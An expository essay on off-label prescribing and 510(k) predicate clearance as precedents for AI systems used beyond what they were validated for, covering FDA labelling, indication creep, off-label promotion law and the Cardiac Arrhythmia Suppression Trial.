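# Off-label use and predicate clearance as precedents for AI used beyond what it was tested for

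## What an approval covers

Off-label use means using an approved medicine or device for a condition, patient group, dose or purpose outside its approved labelling. Predicate clearance, formally 510(k) clearance, lets a manufacturer sell a new medical device in the United States after showing that it closely resembles one already lawfully on sale. Both practices rely on evidence gathered for something else, such as another disease, another age group or an earlier device. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar issue, because developers test a system on some tasks and users then give it many others.

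Regulators approve a medical product for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells consumers in *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* that a company must demonstrate that its drug is safe and effective for the intended use, and that approval means the FDA judges the benefits to outweigh the risks for that use. For example, the benefits of a drug that poisons dividing cells may outweigh its risks for leukaemia but not for a headache. Such a judgement is based on the product's validation, which is the evidence that the product does what its maker claims for a stated use, in stated users and conditions.

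### Labels and statements of intended use

Suppose a company ran trials of a hypothetical drug called Exemplin in adults aged 18 to 65 with major depression. Half took 20 mg a day and half took a placebo. After six weeks, the people on Exemplin had clearly fewer symptoms and only mild side effects. FDA approves the drug, and it gets a label.

A label here is a long document for prescribers, not the sticker on the bottle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements on content and format of labeling* sets its seventeen numbered sections and their order. Indications and Usage comes first, followed by sections that include dosage, contraindications (situations in which nobody should take the drug), warnings, adverse reactions, and use in particular groups such as children. Clinical studies come fourteenth. The same regulation forbids a company to imply a use for which it lacks adequate evidence.

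A drug's indication is the disease, patient group and manner of use it is approved for. FDA's draft guidance *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018) asks companies to name the disease, the age group and anything else a prescriber needs to pick the right patients. For example, a lung cancer drug may be indicated only for people whose tumours test positive for a particular genetic change. Exemplin's indication would read, "Exemplin is indicated for the treatment of major depressive disorder in adults."

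That sentence omits the trials' six-week length and upper age limit of 65 because FDA advises companies to put the details of trials in the section on clinical studies, not in the indication. One reason is that mentioning short trials might lead doctors to stop treating a chronic illness too soon. FDA also advises against listing a mere absence of data as a limitation, unless its reviewers have a reasonable concern about the group in question. If Exemplin's label has no caution about 80-year-olds, a doctor can infer that the reviewers saw no particular cause for worry, but not that anyone studied 80-year-olds.

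A drug's approved use may therefore be broader than what its trials tested as soon as it is approved. *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals* (Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) compared the indications of 105 drugs that FDA approved between 2015 and 2017 with the patients in the trials behind the approvals. For 21 of the drugs, a fifth, the indication covered patients whom the trials had left out or barely included. The difference was most often in disease severity. The main trial of edaravone, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, enrolled people who were within two years of diagnosis and still functioned well, while the indication covers ALS without these restrictions. The one-fifth figure needs some care, because it also counts drugs whose trials enrolled mostly one kind of patient, and Feldman and his colleagues accept that some of the extensions are medically plausible.

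A device's intended use, called its intended purpose in Europe and the UK, determines what evidence its maker must provide. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says that the intended purpose covers the manufacturer's claims about what the device does, who will use it, in what clinical setting, and how its output should influence a decision. One product at the workshop, TORTUS, is software that transcribes consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its maker has declared it a device of the lowest risk class. If it began to help with diagnosis, its intended purpose would change, and probably its risk class and the evidence required as well. In American law, intended use does not depend only on the manufacturer's wording. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* equates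 it with the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling, and regulators may look for that intent in the product's design or distribution.

### Approval and clearance

Exemplin went through approval, which rests on evidence about the product itself. In the United States, high-risk devices such as mechanical heart valves generally need premarket approval, which works the same way. The manufacturer must give FDA enough valid scientific evidence to provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended uses.

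Moderate-risk devices, such as dialysis equipment and many catheters, generally reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already lawfully on sale. Roughly, this means that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the predicate.

"Approval" and "clearance" sound alike in an advertisement, but a buyer can conclude different things from them. Approval means that the regulator reviewed evidence about this product and found it good enough. Clearance means that the product is similar to another product, so how much it reassures a buyer depends on what was known about the other one. FDA can require specific tests for a type of moderate-risk device, but these may show only that the new device matches the old one, in which case the buyer still has to rely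 on the old device's record.

### One change at a time

Exemplin's approval rests on several separate findings. Chemists know what is in the tablet. Pharmacologists have measured how adults absorb and clear 20 mg of it. The trials showed that the drug reduced symptoms of depression at six weeks, and they recorded the side effects that appeared during that time. When a doctor changes how the drug is used, some of these findings no longer apply, and which ones depends on what she changes.

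Suppose a doctor prescribes Exemplin for a different disease, giving it to an adult with chronic back pain at 20 mg for six weeks. She may lawfully do so. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* notes that FDA confines the company's marketing to the labelled uses, while physicians commonly prescribe beyond them. The drug's chemistry is the same, and the list of side effects still mostly applies, provided that people with back pain are similar to the people in the trials in their general health and the other medicines they take. The evidence of benefit does not carry over, because the trials did not test whether the drug relieves back pain. Since approval is a judgement that benefits outweigh risks, side effects that were acceptable in depression need a new justification. Evidence for one use may not support even a closely related one. One of the sample labels in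 FDA's guidance is for an imaginary drug that relieves a migraine attack, although several trials failed to establish that it prevents attacks.

Suppose instead that the disease is the same but the patient is younger, and a ten-year-old with depression takes Exemplin. The evidence of benefit is now more likely to carry over than the evidence of safety. FDA accepts that evidence of effectiveness in adults can sometimes support an approval for children, if the company adds data from children, for instance on safety and on how their bodies handle the drug. It generally does not accept extrapolating safety from adults to children. Children may metabolise a drug differently and face different risks, and they often need a different dose even after correction for weight. Another of the sample labels concerns a blood pressure drug that can harm the developing kidneys of infants under one, which a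 trial in adults could hardly reveal.

An 80-year-old with depression is older than anyone in Exemplin's trials, but her use is on-label because she is an adult. FDA prefers the wording "in adults" when the available evidence does not suggest that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective outside the ages studied. This is often sensible, but it occasionally leads to harm. Feldman and colleagues give the example of spironolactone in heart failure. After a successful trial was published, prescriptions rose fivefold and reached a substantially older population than the trial had enrolled, and deaths associated with high blood potassium tripled among patients given the drug. Age was only part of the explanation, since patients in ordinary practice also differed in the other medicines they took.

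Changing the dose is a smaller departure from what was tested. Suppose an adult with depression takes 40 mg for six weeks instead of the 20 mg used in the trials. The trials make it likely that the drug still helps her, but they don't show how much the second 20 mg adds, if anything, and the mild side effects they list occurred in people who took half as much. If she took 10 mg, almost all of the safety evidence would still apply, but the benefit would be in doubt.

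Finally, an approval can cover treatment that lasts longer than the trials did. Suppose an adult with depression takes 20 mg a day for two years. The trial findings apply to her first six weeks, and there is no trial evidence for the remaining ninety-eight. The benefit may fade in that time, and the trials could not have revealed a harm that takes a year to develop. Yet this use too is on-label, because FDA advises against a time limit in the indication when the illness is chronic and there is no known reason to fear longer treatment, and it gives depression as an example. The agency advises including a limitation where duration is known to matter, as in its example of a drug that may stop working after a single course because patients form antibodies against it.

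So the label can allow uses that the evidence doesn't cover. Taking Exemplin for two years is on-label, but most of that period is as untested as taking it for back pain, which is off-label. When a doctor makes several changes at once, even less of the evidence applies. For a ten-year-old who takes 40 mg for back pain for two years, the original evidence on the tablet's chemistry still applies, but very little else does.

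### Validation drift

Validation drift is the widening gap between what a product has been validated for and what people use it for. It is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term.

Sometimes one product moves to new uses, as Exemplin did from depression to back pain. Drift can also happen across a series of products with the same stated use, when each is cleared by comparison with the one before. This can happen with medical devices through 510(k) clearance, where the accumulation of small differences is called predicate creep. New drugs don't reach the market this way, but if they did, the company could alter Exemplin's molecule slightly and clear Exemplin 2 by comparison with Exemplin, then clear Exemplin 3 by comparison with Exemplin 2, and so on. Even if every comparison were honest and every difference small, Exemplin 10 might be a different drug, and the only trials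 in depressed adults would still be those of the original.

Someone who doubts that Exemplin treats back pain can ask directly whether back pain resembles depression in whatever respect makes the drug work. But knowing that Exemplin 10 resembles Exemplin 9 doesn't settle doubts about Exemplin 10, because resemblance does not pass reliably down a chain. Each version can closely resemble the one before it even if the last is very different from the first.

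With AI systems, both the use and the product can change at the same time. The MHRA warns that these systems may show capabilities beyond their validated scope, which can lead to new uses, and that frequent updates make it hard to keep a safety assessment current. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single stated use to begin with.

### Indication creep, misuse and model drift

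The nearest established term in medicine is indication creep. Riggs and Ubel (2015), in *The role of professional societies in limiting indication creep*, define it as the spread of treatments from the specific patients in whom they were proven to broader, untested populations who may be less likely to benefit. Their example is the cooling of patients after cardiac arrest, and they argue that professional societies encouraged its spread. Djulbegovic and Paul (2011), in *From Efficacy to Effectiveness in the Face of Uncertainty*, distinguish efficacy, whether a treatment can work in an ideal study, from effectiveness, whether it works for individual patients in ordinary practice. Because funders have mostly paid for studies of efficacy, doctors must reason from the average result of a trial to a patient who may be older or have other illnesses. Djulbegovic and Paul doubt that research could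 ever supply reliable data for every such decision.

Djulbegovic and Paul treat indication creep as fundamentally a problem of inference, which arises because doctors try to fit research evidence to individual patients. Brody (2011), in *The Sources of Uncertainty in Medicine*, objected that this leaves out money. He argued that drug companies fund a disproportionate share of research and market to doctors in the guise of education, and that patients often ask for more treatment too. But he granted that marketing rarely invents anything and mostly exploits what doctors already think. If he is right, marketing adds to creep that begins with doctors' inferences, and we should expect some creep even where nobody has a commercial interest.

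Critics have also applied the term to a quite different case. The cancer drug imatinib received its European authorisation for chronic myeloid leukaemia in August 2001, and later gained others, including one for a tumour of the digestive tract. *Paying for the Orphan Drug System* mentions complaints of "indication creep" about this history. The complaints concerned the special incentives for rare-disease drugs and whether a drug with so many uses still deserved them. Each new indication needed its own clinical programme and authorisation, although the company did not have to repeat every study of a substance already known. Because new trials backed each change of use, this was not validation drift. The same would be true of Exemplin if its maker ran a good trial in back pain and won approval based on the result.

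Off-label use differs from misuse because it relies on the drug's trials. A doctor who prescribes Exemplin for back pain is relying on those trials, perhaps more than the results justify, whereas someone who crushes the tablets and snorts them for a high is not.

Model drift, a machine learning term, is a change in an AI system's performance over time because the data or the system has changed, though its use has not. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays may become less accurate after the hospital buys new scanners, even if radiologists still use it for the same purpose. The equivalent for Exemplin would be a tablet that has lost its strength on the shelf. Participants in the MHRA workshop used "model drift" to mean changes in performance beyond a product's validated functionality, which confuses it with validation drift. A hospital can catch model drift by repeating the original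 test and comparing the scores, but this will not catch validation drift, because the product may still pass the test while people use the product for something else.

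## Off-label prescribing and why it is allowed

A doctor in the United States may prescribe Exemplin for back pain, but the drug's maker may not market it for that use without FDA approval. The rules differ because Congress regulated the sale of medicines and left the practice of medicine mostly to the states.

### What the law controls

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after about a hundred Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The Act required companies to give FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they did not have to show that it worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad had taken for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Companies have since had to supply substantial evidence,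 from well-controlled studies, that a drug has the effects claimed on its label.

The uses listed on a drug's label mattered much more after 1962, when the law began to require proof that the drug worked for them. Before then, a doctor who tried a drug on an unlisted disease gave up little proof of benefit, because the law had not required any for the listed diseases either.

Neither law restricted what a doctor could do with a drug once it was on the market. The Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a case about the promotion of a sleep drug, that doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and that FDA generally does not regulate how they do so. The court quoted the Supreme Court's description of off-label use as an "accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating medicines without interfering in medical practice. FDA told doctors in a 1982 bulletin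 that unlabelled uses may be "appropriate and rational" in certain circumstances.

There are a few exceptions to the rule that doctors may prescribe off-label. For example, federal law forbids anyone to distribute human growth hormone for uses the government has not authorised. Doctors also answer to state licensing boards, and patients can sue them for careless treatment.

A company that promotes an off-label use risks a charge of misbranding. A drug is misbranded if its labelling lacks adequate directions for its intended use. If Exemplin's sales staff tell doctors that it relieves back pain, prosecutors can use those claims as evidence that the company intends it for back pain. The label has no directions for treating back pain, and the company cannot add that use without FDA's agreement. Exemplin is therefore misbranded, and the company commits a crime by shipping it to another state.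 The Act does not expressly forbid off-label promotion, a point defendants later used in their arguments.

FDA defends these limits on companies in its guidance document *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025). The agency argues that evidence for one use of a drug guarantees nothing about another, and that penalizing companies afterward comes too late for patients the drug has hurt. A useless drug can harm patients indirectly if they take it instead of one that works. FDA also wants companies to have a reason to run trials. If Exemplin's maker could advertise it for anything once FDA had approved it for depression, the company would have little reason to study whether it treats back pain.

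### How much prescribing is off-label

The estimate of off-label prescribing that later papers still quote comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford's *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), which used a 2001 commercial survey of office-based doctors. In the survey, 3,500 doctors recorded their care of patients on two consecutive working days each quarter (Dartmouth Medical School, *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA*, 2006). The researchers examined the 100 most-used drugs and 60 others chosen at random from those in common use. For each pairing of a drug with a diagnosis, they checked whether the FDA had approved the use and, if not, whether Drugdex, a standard drug reference, listed at least good evidence for it.

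Of an estimated 725 million prescriptions, 150 million (about 21%) were off-label. Of those, 73% had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval, 61% to 84%). So about 15% of all the prescriptions were for uses that FDA had not approved and Drugdex did not support.

The off-label share varied widely between drugs. It was 46% for both anticonvulsants and heart medicines, excluding those that lower cholesterol or blood pressure. It was 83% for gabapentin, an anticonvulsant, and 81% for amitriptyline, an old antidepressant. The evidence was weakest in psychiatry. AHRQ's *One of every five medications approved for certain diagnoses are prescribed*, a summary from the federal agency that helped fund the work, reports strong evidence for only 4% of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs.

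The 21% is probably too low if off-label use includes everything outside the label. Radley and his colleagues compared drugs with diagnoses, so they would have counted Exemplin as on-label for a depressed ten-year-old or for a depressed adult taking twice the approved dose. The 73% refers to uses for which a reference work did not list good evidence at the time, and some of those uses may still have worked well.

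The figures are also 25 years old, and nobody seems to have replaced them with a comparable count across many drugs. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, published in 2025, still uses the 2001 figure for the general rate and says comprehensive measurements are sparse. It also cites a study by Berger and colleagues in which off-label use accounted for up to 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval. *Prioritizing Future Research on Off-Label Prescribing* (Walton, Schumock and colleagues, 2008) used prescribing data from 2005 to mid-2007 to rank the drugs whose off-label uses most needed study. Antidepressants and antipsychotics were prominent on the list, which included trazodone.

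### How an off-label use spreads

Researchers don't know much about how off-label uses catch on. Stafford suggested in 2006 that informal talk between doctors, promising early studies and drug company marketing could all play a part, but his data could not show how much. The history of trazodone shows some of the steps. FDA approved it for depression in 1981, and doctors now prescribe it mostly for insomnia.

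Off-label prescribing often begins with a shared biological mechanism. At low doses, trazodone blocks several receptors in the brain, including one for histamine. Older allergy pills cause drowsiness by blocking histamine too, so a doctor who knows this has a reason to try trazodone on someone who can't sleep. The new condition may also resemble the approved one. FDA has approved gabapentin for the nerve pain that can follow shingles, and doctors commonly prescribe it for other chronic pain. In other cases, the two conditions occur together. Many depressed people sleep badly, so doctors who prescribed trazodone for depression could notice that some patients slept better.

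Then doctors tell each other about it, in conversation or in published case reports. A case report can be a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence that a drug works. Doctors are more likely to write up patients who improved than those who did not, and many people with insomnia or back pain would have improved without the drug.

If enough doctors take up an off-label use, it reaches clinical guidelines, and a recommendation there can make it standard treatment without any change to the label. Trazodone became widely used for insomnia without clear support from guidelines. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use it for insomnia, and the American College of Physicians found too little evidence to judge, although two systematic reviews concluded that it works. In 2019, American doctors prescribed it for insomnia more often than any other drug. It made up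 26% of insomnia prescriptions, compared with 20% for zolpidem, which FDA has approved for that use.

Insurers could slow the spread of off-label prescribing by refusing to pay, and they sometimes do for expensive drugs. But trazodone is cheap, and checking the diagnosis behind each prescription would also cost money. Insurers paid pharmacies an average of $10.66 for an off-label prescription of trazodone and $9.64 for an on-label one, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor can therefore learn little from an insurer's list of covered drugs about whether anyone has tested the use she has in mind.

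Doctors who have prescribed a drug off-label for years may forget that the use is off-label. UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* (2009) describes a survey that asked 1,199 primary care doctors and psychiatrists whether FDA had approved each of 22 uses of particular drugs. On average they were right about 55% of them. Thirteen per cent wrongly believed that FDA had approved quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in dementia, even though FDA had urged caution about that use. Among those who had prescribed it for that purpose, 19% believed this. The researchers suggest that mistaken beliefs drive some off-label prescribing, but prescribing a drug for years could also lead doctors to assume that FDA has approved the use.

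### Why a company may not want a trial

Suppose Exemplin is still under patent and earns its maker $100 million a year from off-label prescriptions for back pain. If a trial shows that it works, FDA will approve the use and the company can advertise it, but sales will rise by only $10 million a year because many doctors already prescribe it. If the trial fails, some doctors will stop prescribing it, and sales will fall by $60 million a year. Even if the company thinks success is 80% likely, it should expect the trial to reduce sales. The expected gain is 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 million a year, and the expected loss is 0.2 × $60 million, or $12 million a year. The company would have to be about 86% sure of success to break even, before counting the cost of the trial.

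If nobody were yet taking Exemplin for back pain, the same trial would be attractive, because the company would have no back-pain sales to lose and approval could open up the whole market. This is one reason some companies do study new uses properly, as imatinib's maker did for one cancer after another. Off-label sales weaken that incentive, because the company already has much of the income that a successful trial would bring.

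After the patent expires, the incentive is even weaker. If ten companies sell generic Exemplin and one pays for a successful trial, pharmacists can fill the new prescriptions with tablets from the other nine. Higher demand might also attract more competitors, according to the trazodone study. An insurer that paid for the trial would face a similar problem because rival insurers could use the result for free.

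Americans and their insurers spent about $294 million on trazodone in 2019. At least 84% of that went on off-label uses, including nearly $195 million on insomnia. A randomised trial for drug approval typically costs an estimated $19 million, so one year's spending on insomnia would have paid for about ten. This comparison is a little unfair, because FDA may want more than one trial, and people who stopped taking trazodone would often have bought another sleeping pill instead. Still, patients and insurers have evidently spent far more on trazodone for insomnia than it would have cost to test whether it works.

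Academic doctors have run some trials themselves, but they have little money, so the trials are often too small to be conclusive. Their results can also conflict, as the disagreement over trazodone suggests.

### The case for leaving doctors free

For some patients, the alternative to off-label treatment is no treatment, or one that has already failed. Researchers long kept children and pregnant women out of trials for fear of harming them, so many labels do not cover them. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites an outpatient study in which 62% of children's visits ended with an off-label prescription. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found rates from 3.3% outside clinical settings in Italy to 94% in a neonatal intensive care unit in Ireland. Congress has since encouraged paediatric trials, but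 doctors have to treat sick newborns now. A law that allowed only labelled uses would have barred most of what the doctors in the Irish unit prescribed.

Rare diseases raise a similar difficulty. A disease with a few hundred patients may never have enough for a large trial, and companies may not expect to recover the cost of one. By older estimates, 50% to 75% of cancer treatment is off-label. Some patients treated this way have run out of approved options and will not live long enough to see a label change.

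Old drugs may be the best example of why the label is an imperfect guide to the evidence. A new use is normally added to the label because a company applies for it, but companies may have no commercial reason to apply when the drug is a cheap generic. Academics can then publish good trials of a new use and the label may still not change for years. Radley and colleagues found good evidence for 27% of off-label prescriptions in 2001, or about 41 million. A ban on off-label prescribing would have stopped these as well as the prescriptions without good evidence.

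These are strong reasons to let doctors prescribe off-label, but they don't apply equally to every use. FDA has approved other drugs for insomnia, so a doctor who chooses trazodone usually has other options, though she may reasonably prefer it because, unlike zolpidem, it is not a controlled substance. The reasons also don't show that doctors choose well, and the survey of what they believe about approvals is discouraging. Doctors could keep their freedom to prescribe while much better evidence is collected. When a newborn benefits from a doctor's freedom to use an unlabelled drug, for example, a record of what happened would help doctors treat later newborns.

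### What a company may say

The best-known prosecution for off-label promotion involved gabapentin, which Warner-Lambert sold as Neurontin. FDA approved it in 1993 as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. The company promoted it for bipolar disorder, migraine and various kinds of pain, partly by paying doctors to attend meetings and speak at them. David Franklin, a scientist who had worked for the company for a few months, sued on the government's behalf in 1996. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million.

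The Neurontin case is good evidence that a company will try to create off-label demand, but it is harder to say how much of the demand the company created. The 83% off-label share is from 2001, after years of this promotion but before the guilty plea, so it cannot show whether prescribing fell once the promotion stopped.

Alfred Caronia's case was much smaller. He sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that FDA had approved for certain patients with narcolepsy. Its active ingredient is GHB, notorious as a date-rape drug, and its label carried FDA's most serious warning. In 2005 a doctor secretly working with investigators asked Caronia whether Xyrem could be used for muscle disorders and chronic pain, and Caronia replied, "Absolutely." He also mentioned reports of patients as young as fourteen and called it "a very safe drug", although the label warned that its safety had not been established in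 patients under sixteen. A jury convicted him of conspiring to misbrand Xyrem, and his sentence was a $25 fine, a year's probation and 100 hours of community service (Skadden, *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction Based on Off-Label Promotion*, 2012).

Caronia appealed, arguing that the government had punished him for speech protected by the First Amendment. The government replied that his crime was misbranding and that his words were only evidence of what Xyrem was intended for. Two of the three judges called this "simply not true" of how prosecutors had argued the case, and they overturned the conviction. They held that the government cannot prosecute companies or their staff "for speech promoting the lawful, off-label use of an FDA-approved drug" (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts*, 2013). The majority reasoned that because doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, keeping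 truthful information from them could make their decisions worse. Judge Livingston dissented because she thought the jury could properly treat Caronia's words as evidence of intent, and she feared that the ruling would undermine the whole system of approval before sale.

Her fear has not come true so far, partly because the majority left open whether prosecutors may use promotional speech as evidence of intended use. In December 2023 another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, allowed this in *United States v. Facteau*. It upheld the convictions of two executives whose company had promoted a sinus device for a purpose other than the one it was cleared for.

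A company still may not distribute a drug for an unapproved use, and its promotional claims can help prove that it intended one. The Constitution does not protect false or misleading claims. In New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where *Caronia* binds the federal courts, prosecutors cannot treat truthful off-label promotion as the crime itself. Since FDA amended its regulations in 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its drug off-label has not been enough on its own to show that it intends that use.

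A company may also want to send doctors a journal article about an unapproved use. In its January 2025 guidance, FDA says it does not intend to treat this alone as evidence of a new intended use if the company follows certain recommendations. The study must be scientifically sound, and the article must be complete and peer-reviewed. The company should state that FDA has not approved the use, describe the serious risks, identify any authors it paid and mention sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. It should also keep the article separate from its advertising for approved uses, for instance on a different web page. The company may add its own presentation of the findings, but without celebrity endorsements, jingles or irrelevant appeals to emotion. The guidance covers devices as well as drugs, so it would apply to a cleared AI tool.

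These recommendations are not binding, and in March 2026 FDA still listed the guidance as "not for current implementation", pending a decision by the White House budget office on the information it asks companies to provide. Companies have somewhat firmer protection when they talk to insurers. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance On Payor Communications To Address Statutory Changes* (2026) explains that Congress has created a safe harbour for truthful information about uses still under investigation, as long as the company discloses the limits of its studies. In a June 2026 draft, FDA proposed to tolerate the same kind of communication about other unapproved uses. Exemplin's maker could then talk to insurers about the unapproved use for back pain, even if the company had no plans to seek approval.

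## What trials found when off-label uses were tested

Nobody has tested a random sample of off-label uses, so there is no direct measure of how often they work. Researchers have compared side effects in patients taking drugs off-label and on-label, and have run trials of a few off-label uses that had become common. They have also tested many adult drugs in children, and those tests come closest to giving a general success rate.

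### Side effects in ordinary practice

Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions from primary care clinics between 2005 and 2009. The clinics' electronic record prompted doctors to enter the reason for each prescription, so the researchers could tell which uses were off-label. It also prompted doctors to enter why they stopped a drug, and the researchers counted an adverse drug event when the reason was a side effect or an allergic reaction. Bejaimal and Jiang (2015), in *Off-label use of prescription drugs associated with adverse drug events*, think this definition may have missed some events.

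The researchers found 3,484 cases in which a patient stopped taking a drug because of side effects. The rate was 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for on-label use, or about 24 and 15 cases for every 1,000 people taking a drug for a year. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk at any given time was 44% higher for off-label use (hazard ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.60).

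Almost all of the excess came from uses without strong scientific evidence, which made up 81% of the off-label prescriptions. Compared with on-label use, the hazard ratio was 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) for these uses and 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) for off-label uses with strong evidence. The data for the strong-evidence group are compatible with anything from a 12% lower risk to a 38% higher one, though Eguale and his colleagues describe the risk as the same as for on-label use.

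It is odd that the same drug should cause more side effects when it is prescribed off-label. In an earlier study of the Quebec records, which Gupta (2012) describes in *Studying the Issue of Off-label Prescribing in Primary Care*, sicker patients received fewer off-label prescriptions. This is evidence against the explanation that off-label patients are sicker to begin with. The way the researchers counted events may explain some of the excess of side effects. If Exemplin lifts a woman's depression, she may put up with a dry mouth. If she takes it for back pain and her back still hurts, she will probably ask to stop, and her doctor will record a side effect. Some of the excess could therefore reflect drugs that didn't help enough to be worth their side effects, which would also fit the much smaller excess among uses with good evidence.

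A smaller Italian study, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found no overall difference between off-label and on-label prescriptions. Among 534 prescriptions for 230 children, 13.0% of the off-label ones and 13.4% of the on-label ones led to an adverse reaction. But children who took two or three off-label drugs at once had much higher odds of a reaction, though this may be partly because they were taking several drugs.

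None of these researchers measured whether the drugs helped. Measuring that requires giving a drug to some patients and not to others.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986 for arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms. Both labels covered life-threatening arrhythmias and milder ones that caused symptoms, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*, a 1989 trade press report. Neither label covered people who had extra heartbeats but no symptoms.

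Many people who survive a heart attack have such extra beats, which start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors had a plausible reason to treat them, because ventricular arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart disease, and the new drugs suppressed it very well. No one had tested whether suppressing it saved lives. In an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist Maloney (1989) adds that the companies marketed the drugs vigorously and played down the risk of causing new arrhythmias in their advertisements. Doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988. The Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises* that about 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989, and that officials believed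 most of these people had arrhythmias that did not threaten their lives.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a trial in June 1987 to test whether this treatment prevented sudden death. The plan was to enrol 4,400 patients and finish in 1992. Eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour. Those whose heart attack was more than 90 days old also had to have a weakened heart. The investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused fainting or near-fainting, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The patients' average age was 61, and 18% were women.

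Before randomising patients, the investigators tried the drugs on each one and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats went away. The trial also included a third drug, moricizine, which FDA had not yet approved. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this first phase, and one of the three drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 (75%). Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they received either the drug that had suppressed their arrhythmia or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which.

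The trial's safety board reviewed the data in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%) (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were meant to prevent cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but 33 patients taking them had died from arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The chairman of the trial's steering committee told reporters that he was "truly stunned and shocked". The investigators stopped giving both drugs at once. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Moricizine stayed in the trial for a time, but it also proved to increase the risk of death.

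A doctor would have found it very hard to notice this harm in her own practice. If she had given the drugs to 50 patients like those in the trial, about four would have died within ten months, instead of one or two. Heart-attack survivors often die without any drug, and the monitors of the other 46 would have shown a much steadier rhythm. National statistics did not reveal the harm either. If all 200,000 people on the drugs had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, about 9,400 more would have died over ten months. That estimate is probably too high, because not all of them had had heart attacks, but it is still small next to the more than 500,000 Americans who died of heart attacks each year. Coronary death rates kept falling steadily while sales of the drugs rose and then collapsed.

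The trial also undermined a use that FDA had approved. Nobody had shown that treating the milder arrhythmias on the two drugs' labels prolonged life. The agency removed those arrhythmias from both labels, even for patients with symptoms, and kept only life-threatening ones. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said only a small portion of current use was for the indication he still considered valid.

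Doctors may then have applied the finding of harm too broadly. The *Preliminary report* warned that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, argues that guidelines nonetheless came to advise, without relevant data, against flecainide and related drugs in people with quite different heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes the same argument. Caution is easier to defend than optimism when the known harm is death, but a trial that shows harm in one group is evidence mainly about that group.

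### How a better reading can go with more deaths

A surrogate end point is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. In the arrhythmia trial, the surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats and the real outcome was survival. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that a drug's effect on the surrogate has to predict its whole effect on the outcome, and that a correlation between surrogate and outcome isn't enough.

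Relying on a surrogate can fail if the surrogate is a symptom of the problem and not its cause. Suppose a heart attack leaves a scar that causes both extra beats and sudden death. Patients with more extra beats will then die more often, but a drug that removes the beats will leave the scar in place. Such a drug would be useless but not deadly, so explaining why encainide and flecainide killed people requires a further effect that the heart monitor did not pick up.

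Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, suggested that the drugs might be dangerous during ischaemia, a shortage of blood to part of the heart, as happens in a new heart attack. They re-examined the trial's data and found that 21% of patients in each group had an event within a year that ischaemia might have caused. But 55 of these events were fatal in the drug group and only 17 in the placebo group. The drugs may therefore have made attacks fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. When the same patients weren't having an attack, they would have had fewer extra beats and looked healthier as a result. The explanation fits the data, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers arrived at it after the deaths and from the same trial.

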